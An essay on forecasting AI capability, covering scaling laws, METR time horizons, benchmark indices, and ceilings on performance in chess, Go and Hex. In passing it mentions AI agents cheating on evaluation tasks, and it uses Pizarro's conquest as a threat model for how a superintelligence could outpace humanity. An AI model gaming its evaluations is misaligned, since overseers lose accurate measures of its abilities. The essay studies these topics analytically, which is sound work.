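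Mathematics is a more recent case. When Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published the MATH test of competition problems in 2021, the best AI they tried solved about 7%. On a small sample of the problems, a doctoral student who didn't especially like mathematics got 40% and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 90%. Google's Minerva reached 50% in 2022, and OpenAI's o1 scored about 95% on 500 of the problems in 2024. AI went from passing the student's score to passing the medallist's in little more than two years. However, two people are a very small sample, and later models may have seen some of the published problems in training.

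The time AI takes to cross the human range depends on effort as well as difficulty. A handful of researchers with slow computers wrote the early chess programs, while AI companies spent billions of dollars in the years when language models crossed the range on MATH. So although the crossing took decades in chess and a few years on MATH, the human range in chess isn't necessarily ten times as wide. Both cases still suggest that the top of the range has often not been a barrier, and that forecasters should not assume AI will always cross the range quickly.

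### Better-equipped and worse-equipped societies

In 1532 Francisco Pizarro, with fewer than 200 men, captured the Inca ruler Atahualpa, who had an army of tens of thousands nearby. People sometimes cite conquests like Pizarro's to illustrate what a superintelligence could do to humanity.

But the Spaniards weren't more intelligent than the Incas. They had steel weapons, horses and guns. The Inca empire had also just been through a civil war, European diseases had probably already reached it, and the Spaniards later relied on many thousands of local allies. Nobody can tell from the outcome how much each of these contributed.

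Institutions also affect what people achieve. When Korea was divided in 1945, the North and South had the same language and much the same culture, and both could in principle have had similar access to foreign inventions. South Koreans now produce many times as much per person as North Koreans. Populations whose minds do not differ can therefore differ greatly in achievement, contrary to an assumption of the argument from gaps.

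Yudkowsky makes a narrower argument by comparing us with people in the eleventh century, who could not have imagined much of what we can do now. He attributes the difference mainly to discoveries that had to happen in sequence, since nobody could invent the transistor before others had learned about electricity. Computers can perform long sequences of steps very quickly. People talking without a break for 150,000 years, with one remark every five seconds, would make about 10¹² remarks in a row, while a single 2013 processor could perform about 10¹⁴ steps in a row in a day.

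A processor step is much simpler than a remark, and many discoveries depend on slow experiments. But the comparison suggests how an AI could gain a large advantage without having better individual thoughts than people. If it could do a century of research in a few years, it would have better technology. Pizarro's victory is some evidence that better technology can help a small group defeat a much larger one.

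### Superintelligence as a multiple of a gap

Some forecasters use the range of human ability as a unit for measuring AI. In the AI Futures Model, from a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo called the AI Futures Project, an AI counts as a superintelligence if, at virtually all cognitive tasks, its lead over the best humans is twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional. A separate milestone for AI research uses the gap between the top researcher and the median researcher at a leading AI company.

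*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, had described superintelligence more loosely, as AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task. Its accompanying forecast of AI progress already used a multiple for AI research, twice the gap between an automated median researcher and a top one. The forecast dated such milestones by estimating how long human researchers would take to reach them without AI, then dividing by how much AI would speed up the work. If the gap would take people 20 years to cross and AI makes research 40 times faster, crossing it takes six months.

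A multiple of a known gap is easier to picture than "vastly more intelligent", because most people in a profession have some idea of how much better its best members are. The definition also leaves open whether the level is attainable. On a task with a low ceiling, such as predicting a pinball's path after 15 bounces, no system could outperform the best humans by enough to qualify. This may be why the definition requires success at virtually all tasks rather than all of them.

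Research judgement, or "research taste", is the ability to choose experiments that will teach researchers a lot. It is the hardest part to quantify, and it matters because AI companies have too little computing power to try everything. *AI 2027* separated it from programming. Its "superhuman coder" carries out experiments better and faster than the best engineers but doesn't have to be good at deciding which ones to run. The AI Futures Model estimates how widely judgement varies among human researchers and places AI systems on the same scale. It assumes that they keep moving up the scale with growth in effective compute, which is the quantity of computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms.

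The assumption is reasonable as a starting point, but there is little evidence for it. Nobody has run a trial in which many researchers choose experiments for the same project and others measure how much each choice contributed. So even estimates of the human range depend heavily on opinion, and the extrapolation extends them to systems better than any human researcher.

### What "twice the gap" means

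"Twice the gap" has no definite meaning without a scale. Suppose the median programmer takes 20 hours to finish a job and the best takes 5. The gap is 15 hours, so an AI ahead of the best programmer by twice that much would have to finish in −25 hours, which is impossible. But the gap can also be measured as a ratio, with the best programmer four times as fast as the median. Applying that ratio twice more makes the AI 16 times as fast as the best programmer, so it finishes in about 19 minutes.

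A ratio seems the natural scale for speed, but the best scale for other abilities is often less obvious. If a top researcher's experiments are worth four times as much as a median researcher's, a superintelligence two such gaps above the top researcher could be 16 times as good on a ratio scale. If the gaps are measured as differences instead, the median is 1, the top is 4 and the superintelligence is 10, only 2.5 times as good as the top. Readers who assumed a different scale from the one used in a model would badly misread its results.

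Games show the problem most precisely. The Elo rating system, which players use in chess and many other games, turns a difference in ratings into an expected score:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

R_A and R_B are the ratings of players A and B. E is A's expected score per game against B, with 1 for a win and ½ for a draw. E is 0.5 when the ratings are equal, about 0.76 when A leads by 200 points, and about 0.91 when A leads by 400, or odds of ten to one.

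Ord points out that an Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic quantity, a player's strength. The odds that one player beats another equal the ratio of their strengths, so every 400 points multiplies strength by ten. A program that gains 100 points a year improves linearly in Elo, but its odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially, by about 78% a year.

Suppose that a typical player in some game has a rating of 1,000 and the champion has 1,400. Adding twice the gap to the champion's level gives very different players on the two scales:

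| Scale | Typical player | Champion | Champion plus twice the gap | Expected score against the champion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elo rating | 1,000 | 1,400 | 2,200 | 0.99 |
| Strength | 1 | 10 | 28 | 0.74 |

The player in the top row would almost never lose to the champion. The one in the bottom row would lose about a quarter of the time, and its Elo rating would be only about 1,580.

General intelligence is even harder to measure. Ord notes that researchers don't agree on what an overall measure should count. Even if they agreed on how to rank every system, they would still need a rule for turning the ranking into numbers. The same progress could show increasing returns on one reasonable scale and diminishing returns on another. The fossil evidence has the same problem, since a straight line on a graph of brain size needn't mean that intelligence grew at a steady rate.

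Some conclusions, such as that an AI beats the best human at a task, hold on any scale that ranks the two correctly. To predict the size of the AI's lead, a forecaster can choose a unit that people have reason to care about, such as the cost of a finished job, the odds of winning a dispute, or the "time horizon", which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI completes at a stated success rate.

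## The case for extrapolating measured trends in AI

Forecasters can extrapolate a trend in AI without first defining intelligence. They need a quantity that researchers have measured in roughly the same way for years, and some reason to expect the pattern to continue. Most current forecasts use how well a model predicts text, the length of the tasks it can complete, or its score on a scale that combines many tests.

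### Scaling laws

A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text. Its *loss* is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A lower loss is better, and a model that always gave the correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. A *scaling law* is a fitted formula that relates a model's performance to its size, data or computation.

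Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published the best-known scaling law in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained more than 400 models and fitted this formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D the number of training tokens. The term with N is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the term with D is the loss added by limited data. The fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

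The team then built Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, and trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens. For those values the formula gives

L = 1.69 + 0.084 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

E is the irreducible error, the loss that would remain for an infinitely large model with infinite data. Some error would remain because text is not fully predictable. For example, nobody can be sure what name a novelist will give a new character. Raising e to the power of the loss gives the *perplexity*. Chinchilla's perplexity is about 7, so on average it is as uncertain as someone choosing among seven equally likely tokens. If the loss fell to the estimated value of E, the perplexity would be 5.4.

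The estimate of that floor soon changed. In *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt* (2024), Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues recovered most of the data points from a chart in the original paper and refitted the same formula.

| | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| E, the floor | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| A and α, for size | 406.4 and 0.34 | 482.0 and 0.35 |
| B and β, for data | 410.7 and 0.28 | 2,085.4 and 0.37 |
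| Chinchilla's loss by the formula | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Chinchilla's distance above the floor | 0.25 | 0.16 |

The two fits give almost the same loss for Chinchilla, which has already been trained, but the new fit leaves over a third less room for improvement beyond it. Some forecasters use the fitted minimum loss to bound the computation that advanced AI would need, so their bounds are uncertain too.

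The computation needed to reduce loss also depends on the floor, the level below which loss cannot fall. Toby Ord told 80,000 Hours that each halving of the error takes a million times as much computation. That matches an older scaling law from Jared Kaplan and colleagues (2020), which has no floor. In that law, loss falls as C^(−0.05), where C is computation, so halving it takes 2^(1/0.05) = 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much computation. Under the original Chinchilla formula, no amount of computation could halve a loss of 1.94, because the result would be below the floor. About 90 times as much computation would halve the part above the floor, if the developer divides it well between model size and training data.

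Genewein and colleagues estimate the growth of effective compute by multiplying three yearly trends: computation per dollar grows 1.5-fold, spending 2.5-fold and algorithmic efficiency threefold. The product is 11.25, which they round down to ten. At that rate, a 90-fold increase takes about two years. If effective compute lowers loss as ordinary computation does, the part of the loss above the floor halves about every two years.

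### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), using a success rate of 50%.

METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task, and averages the times of the successful attempts. For some tasks it has to rely on an expert's estimate. An AI agent then makes six independent attempts at each task, and reviewers check for runs in which it cheated. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which can be written as

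P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^s)

P is the model's chance of success on a task, t is the time the task takes a human, h is the 50% time horizon, and s sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose h is two hours and s is 1. The model has a 50% chance of success on a two-hour task, 20% on an eight-hour task and 80% on a half-hour task, so its 80% time horizon is 30 minutes.

A two-hour horizon means that an AI succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people two hours. Agents usually finish much faster than people when they succeed. The 50% rate is an average, and success varies from task to task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on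 the rest.

Kwa and colleagues found that the time horizon of AI models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024. METR later enlarged the set of tasks, and its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time since 2023 of 131 days, compared with 165 days on the old set. The revision changed the estimates for individual models much more, raising GPT-5's horizon by 55% and lowering that of one version of GPT-4 by 57%.

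The newest figures come from METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, puts the time horizon of recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about a working week and the doubling time at 3.6 months, which is tenfold growth a year. Going from a 40-hour week to a 2,000-hour working year would take 5.6 more doublings, or about 20 months at the latest pace and more than three years at the original pace.

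### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of test problems. Most benchmarks are useful for only a few years, because early models score near zero and later ones near 100%. Anson Ho and colleagues proposed a way round this in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025). They assume that a model's score depends on the gap between its capability C and the benchmark's difficulty D:

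score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here, *a* measures how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. A computer searches for the values of *C*, *D* and *a* that best fit all the known scores at once.

Suppose an old model scores 50% on an easy test and a newer one scores 88%. On a hard test, the newer model scores 12% and the newest scores 50%. If a is 1 for both tests, the newer model is two units above the old one, and the newest is two units above that. The old and newest models are therefore four units apart, even though they never took the same test. The formula also predicts that the newest model would score 98% on the easy test, so running that test would check the method.

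The research organisation Epoch AI uses this approach for its *Epoch Capabilities Index*. *The Epoch Brief* reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon reached 166 in October 2026, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). By 11 November, Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174, which the *Brief* describes as above the trend that held before Astra (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, so the best score has risen by about 19 points a year since then, compared with Epoch's earlier estimate of about 15 points a year for the period after April 2024.

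A new record can partly reflect noise in the scores. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, describes a revision that gives better-founded estimates of that uncertainty. The points also have no fixed practical value, a problem that *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* finds in every measure of AI capability.

### How earlier extrapolations fared

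The best argument for extrapolating is that it has worked on models far larger than the ones that supplied the data. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation, and its success rate on a set of programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth (GPT-4 Technical Report, March 2023). Similarly, Hoffmann's team calculated that a smaller model trained on more data would beat DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter Gopher for the same computation. The model they trained to test this, Chinchilla, scored more than seven percentage points higher than Gopher on a broad set of exam questions.

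Predictions that AI progress was about to stall have often been wrong. "Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" (Hendrycks et al., 2021) extrapolated the gains from larger models and estimated that a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters to score 40% on the test. It concluded that building bigger models would be an impractical route to strong mathematical reasoning. Minerva passed that score a year later with 540 billion parameters, so the estimate was too high by a factor of more than 10²³.

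Hendrycks's team had also extrapolated a measured trend, so the episode counts against careless extrapolation as well as against predictions that progress will stall. The team had measured how much performance improved with model size under the training method of the time. Their curve did not cover the methods Google later used with Minerva: training it on a large collection of mathematical text, having it write out its reasoning, and taking the most common of many answers.

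In November 2024, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pre-training, the text-prediction stage, had levelled off. Companies were already turning to reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching correct answers after long reasoning. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* later found that progress had sped up on three of four measures. Sutskever may well have been right about pre-training, but anyone who took his remark as a forecast for AI in general was wrong.

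A trend for the whole field is more robust than a trend for one technique, because companies switch techniques when returns fall. The field-wide trend can also accelerate. Between August and October 2026, METR examined Anthropic's internal data. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's own capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, but calls that figure very uncertain. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so outsiders can't check the conclusion.

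None of this proves that companies will always find another technique. They had strong reasons to look for one and a lot of money to spend, and both could change. But a forecaster who predicts a stall because one technique is yielding smaller gains should explain why nobody will replace it.

### Low loss is not a capability

Even a perfect forecast of a model's loss would not be enough to predict what the model could do. Loss is an average over all tokens, most of which have nothing to do with the hard part of a task. For example, a model might predict nearly every word of a proof but miss the key idea.

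Small gains in accuracy on each step of a task can also produce large gains in success on the whole task. Suppose a task has 20 steps and fails if any of them goes wrong. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the task 12% of the time. At 95% per step the figure is 36%, and at 99% it is 82%. The ability seems to appear suddenly to someone who tracks only the finished task, even though accuracy on the steps has improved steadily. Predicting the ability from the loss requires knowing how many steps the task has and how loss translates into accuracy on each one.

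The floor E is also a poor guide to how close AI is to human ability. In 2022 Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that people were worse at predicting the next token than even small language models, which could do hardly any useful work. A model can therefore far outperform humans on this measure while being far worse than them at almost everything people want done. OpenAI still considers the measure informative. In November 2026 it reported improvements in the perplexity of its pre-trained models and proposed using perplexity to track the pace of AI, according to the blogger Zvi in *AI #196*.

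Scaling laws can also break. A simple power law is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes, but *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2023), by Ethan Caballero and colleagues, collects many cases in which the slope changes. On some arithmetic tasks, for instance, performance hardly improves for a long time and then improves very fast. The paper proposes a more flexible formula that joins several straight segments with smooth bends and fits such data better. However, locating a bend requires data near it, so the formula cannot predict a sharp one far beyond the largest model tested.

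### Tests that are too short and too tidy

Benchmarks become less informative as models master them. Most of the tasks behind METR's original figures took people eight hours or less, according to its *February 2026 progress report* (2026). When a model passes nearly all of them, many different curves fit the results. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives a range of plausible horizons for Claude Opus 4.6 from 5 to 66 hours. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

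The November update adds longer tasks, but METR has to estimate how long some of them would take a person. Timing a month-long task properly means paying several experts for a month each, and some of those experts will fail. Because METR averages only successful attempts, a task that most people fail can look easier than it is.

Other test suites have the same problem. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* measures how well the model answers without writing out any reasoning. Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks, which made the fitted curve less suitable. To get even a rough estimate, the researchers had to add ten made-up benchmarks with longer tasks.

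In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin argues that METR's tasks are too artificial to reveal much about real work, and that METR compared the models with a small and biased sample of people. METR largely agrees that the tasks are artificial, since a program can score them, mistakes rarely have lasting consequences, and nobody has to coordinate with anyone else. METR has also found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks it.

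OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks that would take four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Completion rates varied with the type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code for the software that serves models to users.

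Those numbers imply a 50% horizon of a little over two hours, compared with about 40 hours on METR's new suite. Naam concludes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that extrapolations of METR's graph badly overstate what AI can do in real research, and that the gap is growing. He bases the second claim on the 80% horizon, which grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

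The evidence from the 50% horizon is more mixed. Fitting METR's type of curve to OpenAI's figures gives a horizon of roughly 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, which means it doubled about every five months. This calculation is crude because it uses only two points per month, and researchers may have changed which tasks they gave the agents. But it suggests that Naam is right about the level and less clearly right about the pace. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, with very different horizons. A forecaster could reasonably take the growth rate from a benchmark, but should take the starting point from the work being forecast.

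Work that depends on judgement may follow a different trend. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best on tasks where a computer can check the answer, and Epoch AI found most of the acceleration on those tasks. Ord thinks performance might plateau in other fields even if AI companies had unlimited computation.

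### What an infinite horizon would mean

Some forecasters expect the time horizon to grow faster than exponentially and reach infinity at a definite date. If an AI could do any task people can do, however long it takes them, with at least 80% reliability, its 80% time horizon would be infinite. A horizon that doubles at a constant rate always stays finite, so the doubling time would have to shrink at some point for AI to reach that level.

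Suppose the next doubling of the time horizon takes four months and each later doubling takes a fraction d of the time of the previous one. If d is below 1, all the doublings together take 4/(1 − d) months. The horizon therefore becomes infinite after 50 months if d is 0.92, but never does if d is 1. *AGI both does and doesn't have an infinite time horizon* changed the corresponding setting in a published forecasting model from 0.92 to 1, which moved the forecast for superintelligence from July 2034 to some time after 2045. The data so far are barely enough to distinguish the two values.

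Ord argues that an infinite horizon would be much less impressive than it sounds. A system's horizon, like its average time between mistakes, can become infinite just because the system stops making errors on one kind of work. For example, an agent with a 1% chance of making a fatal mistake in each hour's worth of work has a 50% chance of finishing a 69-hour task, so its horizon is 69 hours. If the risk falls to 0.1%, the horizon rises to 693 hours, and if the risk falls to zero, the horizon is infinite.

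Such a system might still be poor at learning from a few examples, remembering what it learned last week or having original ideas, because METR's tasks don't test for these. Another AI could also be much more capable even at the tested skills, solving harder problems with less computation. Reaching infinity on METR's scale would therefore not show that a system was superintelligent or had reached a ceiling on intelligence, though it would matter a great deal to people who do the kind of work METR tests for a living.

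### Why early data cannot reveal the ceiling

Suppose instead that the horizon does have a ceiling. Take two versions of the logistic curve, both of which start at one hour and at first double almost exactly every four months. One levels off at 1,000 hours, about half a working year, and the other at 10,000 hours. After n periods of four months, the horizon is

A = K / (1 + (K − 1) × 2^(−n))

where K is the ceiling in hours.

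| Months | Ceiling of 1,000 hours | Ceiling of 10,000 hours | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 16 | 15.8 | 16.0 | 16 |
| 24 | 60.2 | 63.6 | 64 |
| 32 | 204 | 250 | 256 |
| 40 | 506 | 929 | 1,024 |
| 56 | 943 | 6,210 | 16,384 |
| 80 | 999 | 9,906 | 1,048,576 |

After two years and almost six doublings, the first two curves differ by less than 6%, although one ceiling is ten times as high as the other. The upper end of the range for Claude Opus 4.6 was 13 times the lower end, so measurements like that are too imprecise to distinguish the two curves. Forecasters also have to estimate the growth rate, and combining a slightly faster rate with the lower ceiling can remove most of the remaining difference.

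METR does not fit a logistic curve to its own data, partly because tiny changes in the measurements would produce very different ceilings. It has also seen no sign of a slowdown that such a curve could explain. But a ceiling of 1,000 hours would have slowed growth by only about 4% when the time horizon reached a working week, so not seeing a slowdown is very weak evidence against such a ceiling.

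The same data are better evidence about the near future. All three curves predict a horizon of 200 to 256 hours after 32 months, so a planner who needs to prepare for that level can ignore the ceiling. At 56 months, the predictions range from 943 hours to more than 16,000. Forecasting that far ahead requires other evidence about K, perhaps from theory or from tasks on which AI is already close to the best possible performance.

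## Games, where both the gap and the ceiling can be measured

Games are the clearest case for comparing the gaps between players with the ceiling on how well anyone can play. Tic-tac-toe, checkers, chess and Go have no dice or hidden information, and their rules prevent endless games. In each, either one side can force a win or both sides can force at least a draw, so perfect play exists even where nobody knows what it is. Players also compete often enough that their results measure strength well.

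### From tic-tac-toe to Go

Tic-tac-toe has no headroom, and checkers turned out to have very little. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues proved that checkers ends in a draw if neither side makes a mistake. They worked backwards from the end of the game to find the result, with perfect play, of all 39 trillion positions with ten or fewer pieces. They also searched forward from the start until every line of play needed for the proof reached one of those positions. The work took 18 years and at times 200 computers.

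The best human was already close to that ceiling. When the world champion Marion Tinsley played Schaeffer's program Chinook in 1992, he won four games, lost two and drew 33.

Yampolskiy gives checkers as an example of a problem where no further improvement is possible. That is true against a perfect opponent, but a program that never loses could still win more often against people by setting traps they are more likely to fall into.

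Chess has roughly 10⁴⁴ positions. Tables of perfect play cover every position with seven or fewer pieces, but a game starts with 32. *The future of chess* still lists a win for White, a draw and a win for Black as possible results of perfect play. Go has about 10¹⁷⁰ positions, and the result of perfect play is known only on very small boards. In both games, researchers therefore have to estimate the ceiling from the performance of imperfect players.

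### Why a perfect chess player has a finite rating

Turned round, the Elo formula gives the rating lead of a player who scores a share E of the points:

lead = 400 × log₁₀(E / (1 − E))

If chess is a draw with perfect play, a perfect player never loses, but wins only when the opponent makes a serious enough mistake. An opponent who makes such a mistake in half the games draws the other half and scores 25%, which puts the perfect player 191 Elo points ahead. If the opponent makes one in nine games out of ten, the lead is 511 points. The lead would be infinite only if the opponent never drew.

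A chess player who moves at random has some chance of drawing against a perfect player. With about 35 legal moves to choose from each turn and 40 moves to make, the chance of playing a whole game without a mistake is at least 1 in 35⁴⁰. A perfect player's rating is therefore at most about 25,000 points above a random player's. This upper bound is valid but useless, because no engine (chess-playing program) is anywhere near it.

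There is also more than one way to play perfectly. If every sensible first move leads to a draw with best play, a perfect player who picks among them at random might end up in a passive position that a weaker opponent can easily draw. Another perfect player might always choose the move that the opponent is most likely to answer badly. The second player would have a much higher rating, even though neither ever makes a losing move.

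### Estimates of the chess ceiling

Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist who analyses chess games for signs of cheating, gets round this problem by considering every possible opponent at once. His seminar notes, the University at Buffalo's *CSE702 Fall 2025 Week 3 Monday* (2025), call a strategy "top-class" if it can expect at least 25% of the points against any other strategy. He thinks it plausible that Stockfish 17, then the latest version of the leading chess engine, was top-class if it had two hours for its moves and varied its play a little, so that no opponent could prepare for its particular mistakes.

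If he is right, nobody can be more than about 200 points better than Stockfish 17, which puts the limit in the 3,800s. Regan treats 3,500 to 4,000 as a reasonable range for perfect play. The 25% assumption is the weak point because nobody can test Stockfish against players that do not exist yet. In a 2016 forum thread, *Estimated Elo Perfect Play*, he assumed only 10% for the engines of the time, which allowed a lead of 366 points.

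Other methods start from human games. Stronger players make smaller errors, so one can extend the trend to the rating at which the error would reach zero. For one recent set of games that rating was 3,193, which is lower than the ratings of existing engines. One can also extend the trend in how often players choose the engine's favourite move, which would reach 100% at a rating above 5,000. But strong engines agree with one another only about 75% of the time, so perfect play does not require 100%. Regan warns that the engine analysis behind these figures has a strength of only about 3,100 to 3,200, so it can't reliably judge stronger players.

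A contributor to the 2016 thread used thinking time to estimate the limit instead. Each doubling of an engine's thinking time improves its play by less than the last, and extrapolating these shrinking gains gave a limit of roughly 4,400 to 4,800 Elo, though the result depends heavily on which curve one fits. Friedel (2026), in *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?*, puts the ceiling at about 4,000, but he offers this as a judgement, and most of the article is a conversation with ChatGPT. One of his readers had once extrapolated the rising share of draws and got 3,800, or perhaps a little less.

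Regan's range is still an informed guess, but it seems the best of these because it is based on how many points opponents can take, which alone determines a rating.

### What the draws suggest

Chess players who make fewer mistakes draw more often. In the first world championship match, in 1886, 75% of the games had a winner. In Magnus Carlsen's five title matches, fewer than 25% of the slow games did, according to The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022).

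Correspondence chess players, who may use engines and have days for each move, draw almost all their games. *32nd ICCF WC statistics* reports 119 draws in the 136 games of a world championship final that ended in 2022. One player had 13 of the 17 losses, and the others drew 116 of their 120 games against each other. The winner, Jon Edwards, won two of his 16 games, and he describes in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* how hard it has become to win at all.

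Organisers of engine tournaments have to work to avoid draws. In the final of the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), they impose the openings, and both games in a pair start from the same one. Even so, 47% of games in the Season 27 final were draws (*Season 27 superfinal statistics*, 2025). Stockfish won the Season 29 final in April 2026 by 59 points to 41 (*TCEC S29 Superfinal*, 2026), which corresponds to a lead of only 63 rating points over the runner-up, Reckless. In 27,000 fast games against other engines, a January version of Stockfish lost 5% and drew 62% (Schröder, *Diary STC rating list*, 2026).

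This is what one would expect near the ceiling of a drawn game, but equally matched players can also draw when they are far below it. Carlsen and his challengers drew most of their title games, yet Stockfish would beat any of them almost every time. Two engines that learned from similar data might both miss the same winning plan, and their games would be drawn until a better engine found it. The correspondence results are somewhat stronger evidence, because those players had days to look for anything their engines had missed.

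### Twice the gap above the champion

Some forecasters define superintelligence by a multiple of the gap between ordinary and outstanding people. In chess, one can check whether any player could meet such a definition.

The world champion, Gukesh Dommaraju, was rated 2,710 when he began defending his title on 24 November 2026, according to the Hindustan Times' *Gukesh vs vs Sindarov live updates, World Chess Championship Game 1* (2026). He ranked only 26th in the world, so the table below also uses the highest rating any human has reached, Carlsen's 2,882. The table's ratings for a typical tournament player (1,700) and a typical grandmaster (2,500) are assumptions.

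| Ordinary player | Outstanding player | Gap | Outstanding player plus twice the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament player, 1,700 | Champion, 2,710 | 1,010 | 4,730 |
| Tournament player, 1,700 | Record, 2,882 | 1,182 | 5,246 |
| Grandmaster, 2,500 | Champion, 2,710 | 210 | 3,130 |
| Grandmaster, 2,500 | Record, 2,882 | 382 | 3,646 |

For comparison, *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) rates Stockfish 18 at 3,829 in Chess324, chess with shuffled starting positions.

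If the gap is measured from a typical tournament player, doubling it gives a rating of 4,730, which almost certainly no player could reach. A player with that rating would allow Stockfish only about one draw in every 90 games, which is very hard to believe because Stockfish may be able to score 25% against any opponent. Stockfish's lead over the champion is about 1.1 times the gap, and a perfect player rated 4,000 would lead the champion by about 1.3 times the gap.

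If the gap is measured from a typical grandmaster, engines passed the mark long ago. The AI Futures Model uses the median professional in its definition, so a chess engine might well qualify there. Superhuman chess of this kind is therefore either impossible or already possible on a laptop, depending on which of two reasonable baselines is used. The choice of scale matters as much, since measuring the gap in playing strength instead of Elo points lowers the target in the top row from 4,730 to about 2,900.

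Human and engine ratings are not on the same scale, however. The Elo system sets only the rating differences among players who compete with one another, and engines hardly ever play people on equal terms. Adding 500 points to every engine's rating would not change the predicted results of games between engines. In *truth from zero* (2017), Regan noted that the TCEC rated the top engines at about 3,200, while the CCRL, a group of volunteer testers, rated them above 3,400. He thought the TCEC figures were closer to the human scale and put the ceiling at 3,500 to 3,600 on that basis.

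The lists still disagree. Stockfish 18 has 4,093 points on the CCRL's list for Chess960, a chess variant with shuffled starting positions. Ratings above 4,000 there don't refute Friedel's limit, which refers to a different scale and the usual starting position. An error of 300 points in either direction would still leave the top two rows of the table out of reach and the third row well below today's engines, with only the last row in doubt.

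### Go has more room in rating than in stones

The usual rules of Go give the second player extra points that include a half point, so almost every game has a winner. A slightly better player can turn a half-point lead into a full win, and ratings can keep rising where in chess draws would limit them. On DeepMind's own scale, the version of AlphaGo that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 was rated 3,739, and AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185 the next year.

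Go players also have an older measure of the difference in skill, which is the number of extra stones the weaker player needs on the board at the start to make the game even. The best programs seem to be about two stones stronger than top professionals, or possibly three. Ke Jie, one of the strongest players in the world, lost to Tencent's program Fine Art in 2018 with a two-stone handicap. In his 2019 farewell match against the Korean program HanDol, Lee Sedol won one game with two stones and lost another. This is a small sample, and programs have improved since.

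Professionals used to guess that they would need three or four stones against a perfect player. If they were about right, programs have already covered most of the distance from professional to perfect play, measured in stones, even though their ratings rose by more than a thousand points. A doubled gap looks out of reach by this measure too. A good club player needs perhaps eight stones against a top professional, so a program with twice that lead over the professional would have to give the professional 16.

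### Predicting a ceiling from smaller boards

Andy Jones's experiments in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) come closest to a controlled test of extrapolation toward a known ceiling. He used Hex, in which two players take turns placing stones on a diamond-shaped board of hexagons and each tries to connect two opposite sides. A game can't end in a draw, and the player who moves first can always force a win. Two perfect players who alternate going first therefore score 50% each, and the perfect player again has a finite rating.

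Jones trained about 200 models to play Hex on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. He used AlphaZero, DeepMind's method in which a neural network guides a search through possible moves and learns from games against itself. Hex was a good choice because the program MoHex can play perfectly on boards of these sizes, so Jones knew where the ceiling was. He compared each model's Elo rating with the computation used to train it.

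The results followed the same pattern on every board. With very little computation, the models played no better than at random. Beyond a certain point, each tenfold increase in computation added about 500 Elo points, regardless of board size, so a model given twice the computation had an expected score of about 70% against the old version. Ratings then stopped rising because the models were playing almost perfectly.

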